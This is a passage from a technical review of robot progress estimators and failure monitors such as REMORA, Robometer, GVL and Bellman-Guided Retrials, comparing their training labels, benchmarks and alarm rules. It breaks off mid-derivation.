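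*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lowers the target immediately after a physical failure by resetting the current subtask to zero, while finished subtasks keep their credit. In the paper's example, a robot assembling a model airplane has finished six of nine subtasks and is inserting a screw. If it is halfway through, progress is 6.5/9, or 0.72. When the screw slips, the target drops to 6/9, or 0.67. Clumsy work that has not yet failed, such as holding the screw at the wrong angle, only slows the target's rise. Cao and colleagues criticize an earlier method that adds up small gains and losses, because its curve falls only gradually after the screw slips. The same objection applies to REMORA's target.

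A weakness of Grana's rule is that it assumes finished subtasks stay finished, so knocking off a wing that the robot had already attached would lower the progress score by at most the progress made on the current subtask. But the rule is fairly quick to apply. In a trial with 12 annotators, marking subtasks and faulty stretches took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes for assigning progress scores directly.

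Targets like these may not teach an estimator to recognize mistakes. In the table above, training on a target with drops added by hand worked better than training on time alone, but much worse than ReTVL's comparisons. Qin and colleagues found that the resulting score often dropped too little or in the wrong place. They suggest that the model fitted the pattern of numbers without learning what a mistake looks like. Their drops did not follow REMORA's formula, and they had only 30 recordings per task, so their results do not show that REMORA's targets fail.

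Cao and colleagues got better results by continuing Robometer's training on their targets. They measured how often the score dropped and recovered around a marked failure. This rate rose from 58% to 70% for the airplane and from 69% to 85% for a model car. The same additional training on Robometer's original kind of target gave 60% for the airplane and 49% for the car. They did not compare their targets with ReTVL's pairs, so we can't tell from the two studies which kind of label works best.

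### Memory and peak selection

REMORA has to recognize setbacks without confusing stages that look similar. In one of its tasks, a robot picks a medicine bottle from a bin, turns it so a camera can read its code, and places it in a basket. An arm reaching down into the bin may look much like one reaching down into the basket. REMORA's visual memory helps by keeping information from earlier images, such as whether the robot has already scanned the bottle.

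The memory has eight slots for each camera. When a new image arrives, the model uses the memory's current contents to select relevant features from the image and form a proposed update. A learned gate then sets how much of each slot to overwrite. For example, a gate value of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old contents. The model then combines the new image's features with information from the updated memory to predict progress.

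On a parcel-handling task, the memory reduced the average error to 0.0110. Versions given four images instead had errors of 0.0149 when the images spanned a tenth of a second, 0.0120 for one second, and 0.0114 for three seconds. Most of the gain therefore came from information from further back in time, which a few well-spaced images can also provide.

When the memory leaves the current stage unclear, the prediction can have two peaks, and their average fits neither stage, as in the example of the two cups. Taking the higher peak can make the score jump. Suppose the model gives a 55% chance that the robot is grasping, at 0.25 progress, and a 45% chance that it is placing, at 0.80. The higher peak gives a score of 0.25, but if the two chances swap in the next frame, the score jumps to 0.80. REMORA avoids this by taking the peak nearest its previous estimate. If that estimate was 0.24, the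 score stays at 0.25 in both frames.

The score can still fall if the robot drops the bottle at 0.80 and the peak there disappears, because REMORA then has to choose a peak at a lower score. But if a smaller peak remains near 0.80, the rule keeps choosing it, and the score stays high until that peak disappears. A monitor built on REMORA could therefore report a real setback late, and an early wrong choice of peak could persist.

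Wang, Niu and colleagues compared peak selection with the median of the predicted distribution, not with its average. On the bottle task, the average error was 0.033 with peak selection and 0.060 with the median. On the parcel task, where mistakes were rare, the median was slightly better.

### Testing on recorded mistakes

To train and test REMORA, Wang, Niu and colleagues recorded ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 episodes from one type of robot, about 15.7 hours in total. Of these, 263 contain mistakes, which are spread very unevenly across its two tasks:

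| Task | Episodes | With mistakes | Test episodes | Test episodes with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel handling | 1,953 | 18 | 196 | 1 |
| Bottle scanning and storage | 1,203 | 245 | 120 | 25 |

Most of the bottle mistakes come from 244 episodes in which a policy controlled the robot and a person stepped in to correct it. These episodes resemble what a monitor encounters more closely than human operators' mistakes do.

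SARM trained on the same falling targets as REMORA, so the comparison tests the models and not the labels. Rank correlation here compares each model's scores with the targets, including the falling parts:

| Task | Model | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 |
| Parcels | SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | REMORA | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| Bottles | SARM | 0.035 | 0.978 |

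Only one parcel test episode contains mistakes, so REMORA's clear lead on parcels is almost no evidence of how well it handles them. On bottles, its average error was about 5% lower than SARM's, but SARM put the moments of each episode in a more accurate order. REMORA's clearest advantage on bottles was a smoother curve, with changes in slope that differed from the target's by about a third as much as SARM's did. That could help a monitor that raises alarms based on slope, because a jittery score can look like a stall or a setback.

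Average error is also a weak measure of how well an estimator handles mistakes. Error frames make up about 3% of the stage-labeled frames in the bottle data. They come in stretches that average 55 frames, or just under two seconds, and the target typically falls by about 0.1 during each stretch. An estimator could miss many of these drops and still have a low average error.

Every episode in ReSTEP ends in success because every mistake was corrected, so the data include no runs in which, for example, the robot hovers with an empty gripper until time runs out. The study measures how closely a score follows its target. It does not set a threshold, raise alarms or count how many failures a monitor would have caught.

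### Rollouts that never recover

A failed rollout is harder to label than a corrected mistake because it never reaches a known end point. Some monitors still learn from failed rollouts, including BCVA and one that Wagh and colleagues train with a loss that contrasts successes with stalls.

One option is to assign labels by rule. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels error segments 0 and successful corrections 1. In a rollout that fails without recovering, the label starts at a value based on the rollout's similarity to successful runs and shrinks with the cube of the share of time left, so halfway through it is one eighth of its initial value. This gives some credit to the early part, where the robot often approached the object correctly. Because the labels reflect the quality of actions rather than progress, every frame of a successful demonstration gets 1, and an estimator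 trained on them would not show how far a task has advanced. Liufu and colleagues use the labels to train a policy that imitates the highly rated actions, and run no failure detector during a rollout.

Nie and colleagues label failures only by how the progress score should compare with earlier scores. After a cup falls from the gripper to the table, progress is clearly lower than just before, but it is hard to know how much remains. During a stall, the score should stay near its earlier level. If the robot never advances beyond some point, the score should not exceed its value there. After a drop, the score should be lower than before by at least a set margin. If the score was 0.60 before the drop and the margin is 0.05, any score above 0.55 incurs a penalty equal to the square of the excess. A missed grasp counts as lost progress only if the robot had already been holding the object.

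They then tested these labels on 46 simulated rollouts in which the robot lost progress and never regained it. With time labels alone, the estimator's scores satisfied 41.6% of the required relations. Adding relation labels raised this to 54.5%, which still left almost half of the relations violated in the rollouts where a monitor would most need to raise an alarm. Training further on relations alone reached 58.9%, but the scores then varied by only 0.002 within a rollout, too little to show whether the task was advancing. Training therefore still requires time labels to set the scale of the scores, even though these labels are wrong for the failures.

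## Using a general-purpose progress model

Most of the estimators described so far need recordings of the task they will monitor. A general-purpose progress model needs only the camera video and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", so one model can score many tasks, including new ones.

### GVL: scoring shuffled frames

The quickest way to get such a model is to prompt an existing vision-language model. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Generative Value Learning (GVL). GVL samples 30 frames from a video and prompts the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main tests, to give each frame a completion percentage. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reprints, includes a warning that the robot may be unskilled and may move further from finishing the task, and an instruction to give negative percentages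 to frames that look worse than the starting scene.

When the model received frames in their original order, it gave steadily rising percentages to almost any video, whether or not the robot succeeded. GVL therefore shuffles the frames, so the model has to estimate progress from what each frame shows rather than from its position in the input. The prompt still identifies the first frame of the video, because many robot videos look equally plausible backwards. Without that frame, the model could not distinguish putting a cup on a shelf from taking it off.

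The model scores all the frames in one response, so each score can take the earlier ones into account. On recordings from one robot dataset, the rank correlation between score and time was 0.74 with GVL and −0.08 when the model scored each frame separately. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, GVL's median correlation was only 0.12, but it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one example recording with its correct scores.

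GVL can also classify finished rollouts. Failed attempts often contain repeated or irregular movements, which makes it harder for the model to put their frames back in order. Ma and colleagues counted a rollout as a success if the correlation was at least 0.5. On six simulated tasks where the policy succeeded about half the time, this threshold classified 71% of rollouts correctly, or 75% with one example in the prompt. A live monitor would have to resend the frames recorded so far at every check. The method is also poorly suited to wiping and stirring, because their frames have no single correct order.

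### Robometer: learning from comparisons

Several studies above used Robometer, a vision-language model, as a baseline. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than a million recordings, which cover 21 types of robot and include simulations and videos of people. For each video frame, Robometer outputs a progress score and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better.

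The progress labels are normalized time, which makes sense only for successful recordings. The model instead learns from failed runs through comparisons, which don't require anyone to label how far a failed run got. It receives a failed and a successful recording with the same instruction and outputs a probability p that the successful one is better. The loss is −log p, so it is 0.22 if p is 0.8 and 1.61 if p is 0.2. Other pairs compare a recording with one of a different task, or a clip with a rewound version of itself. Liang and colleagues cut every video to eight frames so that the model could not infer the answer from the video's length.

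The comparison has its own output, so an unlabeled failed run affects the progress score only through the layers that the two outputs share. This indirect effect was large on robots and scenes outside the training data. There, a version trained only on progress labels gave successful runs a final score just 0.08 higher than failed ones. Adding comparisons without failed runs widened the gap to 0.24, and including failed runs in the comparisons widened it to 0.32.

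### The failure-detection test

Liang and colleagues tested failure detection on 100 recordings of a Franka robot arm doing seven tasks, such as moving a banana and folding a towel, in scenes outside the training data. The robot succeeded in 30 recordings and failed in 70. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped too early.

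Their rule computes the correlation between progress and time over a sliding window:

r = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here pᵢ is the progress score at time tᵢ, and t̄ and p̄ are the averages over the window. r is 1 when the score rises in a straight line and −1 when it falls in one. The rule flags a failure the first time r drops below a threshold. In the examples that Liang and colleagues plot, the threshold is −0.5 and the window usually holds five scores. A recording counts as a success if the rule never flags it, or if Robometer's completion probability reaches 0.5.

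They compared this with four alternatives. Token uncertainty measures how unsure a policy is about its next action. VLAC predicts changes in progress between images, RoboReward rates completion from 1 to 5, and GPT-5 mini is a general-purpose model. The table shows averages over the seven tasks:

| Method | True positive rate (failures caught) | True negative rate (successes left alone) | Reported F1 |
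|---|---|---|---|
| Token uncertainty | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| VLAC | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| RoboReward | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Robometer | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but this column is inconsistent. It lists 0.48 for a method that catches no failures, which should have an F1 of 0. The figures for token uncertainty and VLAC make sense only as scores for identifying successes, while the other three are scores for identifying failures. VLAC's F1 for identifying failures would be about 0.81, the same as Robometer's. With 70 failures in 100 recordings, even a monitor that raised an alarm every time would get 0.82.

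The other two columns are more informative. Robometer's balanced accuracy is about 74%, compared with 66% for RoboReward, 60% for GPT-5 mini and 53% for VLAC. Robometer needed no training on these tasks, but it raised false alarms on 30% of the successes. Its results varied by task. It caught 82% of failures without a false alarm on stirring a pot, but on folding a towel it caught only 54% and raised false alarms on 44% of the successes, which is close to guessing.

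### What the rule does to slow runs

Correlation ignores how fast the score changes. These invented examples use a window of five scores and a threshold of −0.5:

| Situation | Scores | Correlation | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 1.00 | No |
| Slow, steady progress | 0.400, 0.402, 0.404, 0.406, 0.408 | 1.00 | No |
| Dropped cup | 0.60, 0.58, 0.30, 0.28, 0.27 | −0.90 | Yes |
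| Short pause | 0.412, 0.411, 0.411, 0.410, 0.410 | −0.94 | Yes |

The rule therefore doesn't raise false alarms when a robot works slowly but steadily, even at a small fraction of the normal speed, but it can when the robot pauses. During a pause, changes in the score are mostly small random errors, and the rule treats a drift of 0.002 much like the fall in score after a dropped cup. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, any given window of five scores has about a 20% chance of falling below −0.5. With nine scores, the chance is about 9%. Real stalls also trigger the rule only by chance, because a stalled robot's score is flat too.

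The test also does not count some false alarms that would matter in use. If a slow run triggers the rule halfway through and Robometer later detects that the task is complete, the recording counts as a success. On a live robot, the alarm would already have interrupted the work.

### RoboValue: testing the scores in more detail

Checking only whether a score separates successful runs from failed ones does not show whether it changes correctly during a run. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 2,792 annotated recordings of 35 two-armed tasks, 15 simulated and 20 real. The models tested included Robometer, other trained models and general-purpose ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol. TOPReward uses the probability that a vision-language model answers "true" when asked whether the task is complete. Flora grades partial completion. Robo-Dopamine also received one demonstration of each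 task.

The table's first three columns show the rank correlation between the score and the correct order of progress. In the second, each video is played forwards and then backwards, so the score should rise and then fall. In the third, similar scenes recur at different stages. The fourth column shows the share of failure and recovery sequences in which the score moved in the right direction at every stage. The last shows the average error in locating the start of a failure, as a share of the recording's length.

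| Model | Successful runs | Forwards, then backwards | Recurring scenes | Failure and recovery | Error in locating failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 24.8% | 29.8% |
| TOPReward, 32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 16.0% | 37.0% |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 26.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 32.5% | 29.7% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 8B | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 38.8% | 28.4% |

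TOPReward's scores mostly kept rising when the video ran backwards, so its good result on recurring scenes is weak evidence of memory. A score that rises with time would do well there too. Robometer responds well to reversed video, which its training included, but fails to track progress when a robot repeats an action, such as putting several pens in a holder. A monitor could then mistake the second pen for a setback. GPT-6.1 Sol did well on all three ordering tests without any robot-specific training. It was prompted to keep credit for finished steps and remove it if a step was undone.

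All the models were much weaker on failures. Liu and colleagues recorded three continuations of the same kind of mistake: the robot ignored it, corrected it, or tried to correct it and failed. When the robot ignored the mistake, Robometer's score fell during the initial failure in 49% of cases and then did not rise in 46%. Only the score's direction counted, so random guessing would do about as well. The score rose in 80% of cases after a successful correction, but fell in only 45% after an unsuccessful one. A monitor using Robometer might therefore stop a recovery early because the score is rising, even though the object is still on the floor.

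Locating failures was also difficult. Liu and colleagues took the start of the largest drop in the score as the model's estimate of when the failure began. Robometer's estimates were off by an average of 30% of the recording's length, or 18 seconds in a one-minute recording.

Many tasks can be done in several orders, such as placing either the cup or the tea canister first. Liu and colleagues measured whether the same step raised the score by a similar amount in each order. Their measure is 1 if the rises are identical and 0 if they vary by as much as their typical size. Robometer got 0.32 overall and 0.02 on the tea set, and GPT-6.1 Sol got 0.67 overall. A monitor that checks for a certain rise after each step could raise a false alarm because the robot chose another order.

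Changing the robot or the scene hurt performance less. In the standard setting, Robometer gave a successful run a higher final score than a failed one in 81% of pairs, compared with 85% with a different robot and 79% in changed scenes. However, its error in locating failures rose to 35% with the different robot.

Robometer is also unreliable when the robot handles the wrong object. Liang and colleagues show an example where its score correctly stays low after such a mistake. But when Liu and colleagues kept the video the same and changed the object named in the instruction, Robometer scored the correct instruction higher only 54% of the time.

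### Adapting a general model to particular tasks

Liang and colleagues improved Robometer by fine-tuning it on about 11,000 recordings of failures and corrections. They trained a small set of added weights for eight hours on one GPU. Robometer's agreement with the correct ranking of runs rose from 0.44 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues found less benefit when they compared Robometer with their own SARM2. They first measured the mean squared error on demonstrations of ten tasks, then had each model sort 36 rollouts of two of these tasks into successes, partial successes and failures:

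| Model | Error on demonstrations | Shorts folding, correct of 36 | Whiteboard cleaning, correct of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.107 | 14 | 10 |
| Robometer | 0.093 | 22 | 16 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.043 | 30 | 18 |
| ReWiND, trained on the ten tasks | 0.036 | 21 | 22 |
| SARM2 | 0.020 | 33 | 30 |

Without fine-tuning, Robometer's score often came close to 1 early in a demonstration, leaving little room to show further progress. Fine-tuning on the ten tasks helped with folding, which is common in robot datasets, but hardly at all with cleaning a whiteboard. Even after further training on labeled rollouts, its score sometimes rose when the robot was struggling. The comparison comes from SARM2's developers, but it suggests that a general model handles new tasks better the more they resemble its training data.

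Another approach is to learn from the unlabeled recordings that a robotics team already has. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) first trained a vision-language model's image encoder on 25 hours of robot recordings. The encoder learned to predict how the scene would change after a given command, which command had caused a change, and what a hidden part of an image contained. They then fine-tuned the whole monitor on labeled episodes from four tasks. The monitor outputs the current phase, such as picking or placing, and the probabilities of failure and completion, rather than a progress score.

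With 52 labeled episodes, 13 per task, RoboMonitor identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time. Robometer reached 88.8% when fine-tuned on the same labels, and 91.7% with 100 episodes. The claim that RoboMonitor needs few labels therefore holds for phases but not for failures. With 52 episodes, the area under its precision-recall curve for failures was 0.46, compared with 0.59 for Robometer. With 100 episodes, RoboMonitor's figure rose to 0.72, while its phase accuracy improved by only half a percentage point. The extra labels helped failure detection more because failures are rare, whereas every episode contains examples of the phases.

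Ajith and colleagues also ran RoboMonitor as part of a complete system, which finished 39 of 40 simulated tool-sorting trials and 35 of 40 real trials of packing reels into a container. They saw no false alarms that triggered a recovery. These completion counts do not show how many failures the monitor caught.

### Choosing between a general and a task-specific model

A general model suits a robot that does many different tasks because it can be used without any labels. But its threshold still has to fit the task. Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe the scores of untrained vision-language models as rough indications that often need rescaling or a threshold before use. Labeling a small set of rollouts is practical, since Chen, Zheng and colleagues needed two to three hours to label about 100 for each task. Those labels can be used to test the general model on the task and, if it doesn't work,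 to help train a smaller one.

Robometer may be too slow for failures that need a quick response. In an experiment where it ranked six possible futures on a data-center GPU, it took 0.6 to 1 second to process them. If a live monitor took that long for each score, a window of five scores would span about 2.4 to 4 seconds. That may be acceptable when an arm is hovering but not when a cup is slipping. The small estimator that Wagh and colleagues compared with Robometer and GVL takes about 6 milliseconds per image.

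The strongest reason to train an estimator on the task itself is to catch small physical errors. A written instruction rarely specifies how firmly to hold a cup or how far to insert a plug. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer cannot measure contact forces or grasp stability, so it may miss such problems until they become visible. It can also miss brief events in long tasks. Eight frames spread evenly over two minutes are about 17 seconds apart, enough time for a robot to drop an object and pick it up again. For a precise task that a robot repeats all day, a small estimator that uses a wrist camera and the measured gripper width is probably worth the labeling effort. A general model suits a changing set of tasks with large, visible results, as long as a person or a second check confirms that a recovery has worked.

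## Comparing achieved progress with expected progress

Robometer's correlation rule checks only whether the progress score is rising, so it raises no alarm when a robot advances steadily at a tenth of its normal speed. In June 2024, Du and colleagues proposed a stricter method, Bellman-Guided Retrials, which checks whether the robot advances about as fast as the expert in the demonstrations would from the same situation. If the robot falls short, the method raises an alarm, pulls the arm back and steers the policy towards a different approach. It needs no failed runs, because the demonstrations that train the policy also show how fast the task should go.

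### Deriving the test

With the reward of −1 per step used earlier, a value of −60 means that an expert needs 60 more steps, so 20 steps later it should be −40, a rise of 20. Over any k steps, an expert's value should rise by k. This follows from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the reward collected on the way to a later state plus the value of that later state:

V(t − k) = −k + V(t)

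Here V(t) is the value at step t. The difference between the two sides is the Bellman error, hence the method's name. Rearranging the equation gives the rule for an alarm:

V(t) − V(t − k) < k

If the value is −60 and the monitor checks again 20 steps later, the same rule covers slow work, stalls and setbacks:

| Situation | New value | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's pace | −40 | 20 | 20 |
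| Slow approach | −52 | 8 | 20 |
| Stall | −60 | 0 | 20 |
| Dropped cup | −90 | −30 | 20 |

A small gain does not show whether the policy acted badly or the earlier prediction was too optimistic. In Du and colleagues' example, a robot sees a handle that looks easy to grip, so the estimator predicts quick success, but the handle is slippery and the gripper closes on nothing. The prediction was too optimistic for this handle, even if the policy did exactly what an expert would have tried. The robot should try something else in either case. Amin and colleagues use a related quantity, the advantage, to train a policy rather than to raise alarms.

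### Why an earlier prediction helps

After a mistake, the camera image may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the estimator's training data, and the estimator's score may then be unreliable. Du and colleagues compare that score with a prediction made k steps earlier, when the robot was probably still in a familiar situation. The earlier prediction gives a trustworthy figure for what the score should be now. In their experiments, the score departed suddenly and widely from that figure after unfamiliar mistakes. In one plotted rollout, a plastic lime slipped out of the gripper three times, and each time the gain in score fell below k within a few frames.

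However, only one of the two predictions is likely to be reliable. If the estimator gives the unfamiliar image too high a value, as Robometer and Robo-Dopamine often did after a robot dropped an object, the gain looks normal and the detector raises no alarm.

The earlier prediction also stays reliable for only k steps after a mistake, because from then on both predictions are made after it. The comparison can still detect a stuck robot, because a constant error cancels out. If the true value is −90 but the estimator gives −50 at both moments, the gain is still 0. The comparison is less dependable when the robot keeps moving, because an estimator that relies on the arm's pose may still give rising values. Du and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their estimator only camera images.

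They usually set k to 20. Their robot ran at 20 steps per second, so the monitor compared each prediction with the one made a second earlier.

### Allowing for uncertainty

Applied literally, the rule would raise a false alarm about half the time even when a robot moves at exactly the expert's pace, because random errors in the two predictions would push the gain below k. Du and colleagues therefore use an estimator that outputs a distribution over 50 bins, each covering 2% of progress.

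Subtracting the earlier distribution from the current one gives a distribution of possible gains. For each possible gain, the calculation adds up the probabilities of all pairs of bins that differ by that amount. If the errors of the two predictions are independent, the standard deviation of the gain is:

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Two predictions with standard deviations of 3.5 steps each therefore give a gain with a standard deviation of about 5 steps. The monitor raises an alarm only if the mean gain plus two standard deviations is still below the expected gain:

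| Mean gain | Standard deviation | Mean plus two standard deviations | Expected gain | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 steps | 5 steps | 22 steps | 20 steps | No |
| 4 steps | 5 steps | 14 steps | 20 steps | Yes |

The first robot seems to be moving at 60% of the expert's speed. Given the uncertainty, a gain of 20 is still plausible for this robot but not for the second.

The margin also determines the detection delay. Suppose a robot moves at the expert's pace and then stops. After it has stood still for m steps, its gain over the window is k − m, so the alarm triggers once m exceeds 2σ. If the standard deviation σ is 5 steps, the alarm triggers after just over 10 steps, or about half a second. A longer window does not delay this alarm as long as σ stays the same.

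If the estimator is very uncertain, the margin can suppress the alarm. With a standard deviation of 10 steps, a complete stall gives 0 + 20 = 20, which is not below 20, so the monitor raises no alarm. This partly undermines the argument about unfamiliar images, because the monitor becomes less sensitive if such an image makes the estimator spread its probability over many bins.

A margin of two standard deviations does not guarantee few false alarms. If the errors are normally distributed and the estimator predicts their size correctly, a robot moving at the expert's pace has a 2.3% chance of triggering the alarm at any one check. But a rollout contains many checks, and over 20 independent ones, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. The true figure could be higher or lower. For instance, predictions made a second apart probably share some errors, which cancel when one prediction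 is subtracted from the other, so the calculated margin is wider than necessary.

### Converting bins into steps

The 50 bins measure relative progress, but k counts steps, so the two need a common unit. If a typical demonstration takes 100 steps, each bin covers 2 steps, and an expert should advance 10 bins in 20 steps. If it takes 200 steps, each bin covers 4 steps, and the expected gain over the same 20 steps is 5 bins.

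Without converting bins to steps, the monitor would raise false alarms. In the 100-step task, a robot moving at the expert's pace has a mean gain of 10 bins. If the standard deviation is 2.5 bins, the upper bound is 15 bins. Comparing 15 directly with k = 20 would raise an alarm on a perfect run. Converted to steps, the upper bound is 30, so there is no alarm. Du and colleagues do not state which conversion they used, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose one.

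The bins also limit how long a task can be. Du and colleagues train the estimator to spread its probability equally over the correct bin and its two neighbors. An estimator that learns this target perfectly still has a standard deviation of 0.8 bins per prediction, so the two-standard-deviation margin on the gain is 2.3 bins. In a demonstration of more than about 430 steps, or 22 seconds, an expert advances less than 2.3 bins in 20 steps, so even a complete stall would never trigger the alarm. Longer tasks need a longer window or, if the estimator is accurate enough, narrower bins.

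Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, solve the problem of units by dividing elapsed time by the average length of a successful demonstration. They also measure from the start of the rollout instead of over a moving window. Their score is how far the robot lags behind schedule:

lag = t/μ − estimated progress

Here μ is the average demonstration length. If μ is 100 steps and the robot has reached a progress value of 0.40 at step 50, the lag is 0.10. The monitor raises an alarm when the lag exceeds a threshold and does not penalize a robot that is ahead of schedule.

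The two designs respond differently to the same delay. If a robot pauses for 20 steps early on and then works at the expert's pace, its lag stays at 0.20 for the rest of the rollout, while a 20-step window no longer includes any of the pause 20 steps after the robot resumes. The robot in the first case above, which gains 12 steps in every 20, never triggers the window rule but falls steadily further behind schedule.

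Bhardwaj and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. Their score includes elapsed time, and failed rollouts tend to run longest, so elapsed time alone might account for some of the separation between failures and successes.

### Retrying without repeating the mistake

After an alarm in Bellman-Guided Retrials, the robot retracts its arm to a neutral position. The method stores the arm's position at the time of the alarm as a place to avoid. The policy then starts again from the scene as the failed attempt left it.

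The policy in these experiments is a diffusion policy, which generates actions from random noise and so can propose different movements for the same scene. On each new attempt, the method samples several action chunks and measures how close each one would bring the arm to any stored failure. It executes the chunk whose closest approach is the most distant. Suppose the policy proposes three chunks:

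| Chunk | Closest approach to failure 1 | Closest approach to failure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 cm | 9 cm |
| B | 6 cm | 5 cm |
| C | 10 cm | 1 cm |

With only failure 1 on the list, the method picks chunk C. Once failure 2 is added, C comes within 1 cm of a stored failure and A within 2 cm, so the method picks B. The policy outputs target positions for the arm, so the method can calculate these distances without predicting how the arm will move. Du and colleagues sampled ten chunks in simulation but only three on the real robot to save time.

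This skewed sampling works after a single failure and requires no retraining, but it can only choose among movements the policy already proposes. It also stores the arm's position at the time of the alarm, which may differ from where the mistake happened. If the cup slips as the arm lifts it, the stored position may be above the cup, on a path that a correct attempt would also take.

### The experiments

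Du and colleagues tested the method on four sets of tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a shower caddy, simulated | 500, by people | An invisible obstacle blocks two of the places to grip it |
| Lifting objects, simulated | 3,600, by a script | Familiar objects, ten new ones, and new ones chosen because the policy did badly on them |
| Lifting toy kitchen objects, real | About 600, by people | Familiar objects, new ones, and objects made slippery with plastic film |
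| Opening a tool cabinet, real | By people, number not given | Same setup as in the demonstrations |

Each simulated result comes from three versions of the policy and estimator, each trained with a different random seed and tested in 100 trials. Each real-robot result comes from 20 trials. All methods used the same objects and starting positions, matched as closely as possible on the real robot.

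The full method raised the average success rate by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 50 on the real robot. With 20 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so the gain on the real robot is clear, but small differences between versions of the method could be due to chance.

Without the method, the policy often missed an object and then hovered above it with a closed gripper. Retracting the arm also helped with a problem specific to the real robot, whose only camera was on its wrist. If the arm reached towards the wrong spot, the object could leave the camera's view, and the policy then reached for a bare patch of table. The alarm detected this, and retracting the arm brought the object back into view.

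Two comparisons separate the parts of the method. A fixed-interval baseline retracts the arm after a set number of steps, based on the average length of a demonstration plus some extra time. Another version keeps the progress alarm but drops the skewed sampling. The table shows the average number of steps to success in simulated object lifting, where a failed trial counts as the maximum of 400 steps:

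| Objects | Policy alone | Fixed interval | Alarm without skewed sampling | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 171 | 184 | 160 | 136 |
| New | 198 | 202 | 172 | 172 |
| Difficult | 246 | 232 | 192 | 177 |
| Average | 205 | 206 | 174 | 162 |

Retracting at fixed intervals saved no steps on average, while the progress alarm saved 31 steps and adding skewed sampling saved another 12. This comparison is Du and colleagues' best evidence that the timing of retries matters. The alarm without skewed sampling also had a higher success rate than fixed-interval retraction in all but one test condition.

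A higher success rate alone could account for the whole drop from 205 to 162 steps, even if successful attempts became no faster. If every success takes 120 steps, a success rate of 70% gives an average of 204 steps, and a success rate of 85% gives 162.

The 400-step limit also excluded time spent on recovery, so retries used less of the allowed time than they would on a robot with a deadline. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) includes the arm's retreat steps in the time limit and gives the policy without recovery the same limit.

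The researchers lost access to the cabinet setup after testing only the policy by itself and the full method, which more than doubled the success rate. The policy often pushed the handle too close to its pivot and got stuck. After an alarm, the arm withdrew and often pushed from a different point with more leverage. The fixed-interval baseline was not tested, so it is unclear whether the progress alarm was necessary or whether retrying at regular intervals would also have freed the arm.

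### Later tests of the two parts

The fixed-interval baseline may have been easy to beat. Du and colleagues observed that it retracted the arm too often. Its timing was based mainly on the expert's average speed, so it could interrupt a slower policy during attempts that were going well.

*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a timer that triggered a retreat at 1.2 times the step by which 75% of the policy's successful rollouts had finished. Recovery clearly helped on only one of the four simulated tasks, hitting a block with a hammer, where the timer raised success by 15.3 percentage points. A monitor that also checked whether the arm had nearly stopped moving triggered the same retreat and raised success by 14.9 points. This suggests that a progress alarm should have to beat a timer tuned to the policy before the gain is credited to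 the progress estimate. The result does not refute Du and colleagues' finding, because the monitor measured motion instead of progress.

Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, tested the skewed sampling separately. They built a version of Bellman-Guided Retrials for their own setup, in which attempts ended through feedback from the environment or a time limit instead of a progress alarm. They compared it with simply letting the policy try again:

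| Benchmark | Policy alone | Plain retries | Retries with skewed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill and RoboSuite, six tasks | 47.0% | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| RoboMimic, three tasks | 52.2% | 64.9% | 65.1% |

Retrying helped considerably, but avoiding earlier failures had no measurable added benefit. Hao and colleagues attribute the lack of added benefit to failed attempts that move the object. If the gripper pushes a can aside, a stored position next to the can's old location is no longer useful. Skewed sampling may have helped so much in Du and colleagues' caddy task because the invisible obstacle stayed where it was. Without skewed sampling, the robot kept trying the blocked grips.

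Hao and colleagues also tried a real-time alarm that compared values from the start and end of each action chunk. Across six task settings, the policy had a success rate of 56.2% with this alarm, 68.3% with plain retries, and about 54% without retries. With the alarm, the robot kept returning to earlier positions and made no further progress. This result shows that an alarm based on falling value can cancel almost all the benefit of retrying, although it does not directly replicate Du and colleagues' work because the value function and recovery differed.

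### A policy slower than the expert

The test assumes that the policy should work at the expert's speed. Du and colleagues justify this by treating the value function as a good approximation for both the expert and the policy, since the policy imitates the expert. But a policy may move more slowly throughout, for example because an engineer has limited the arm's speed for safety. It then gains less than k steps in every window, even if it makes no mistakes.

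If the policy works at a fraction v of the expert's speed, its mean gain is v · k. The alarm condition becomes:

v < 1 − 2σ/k

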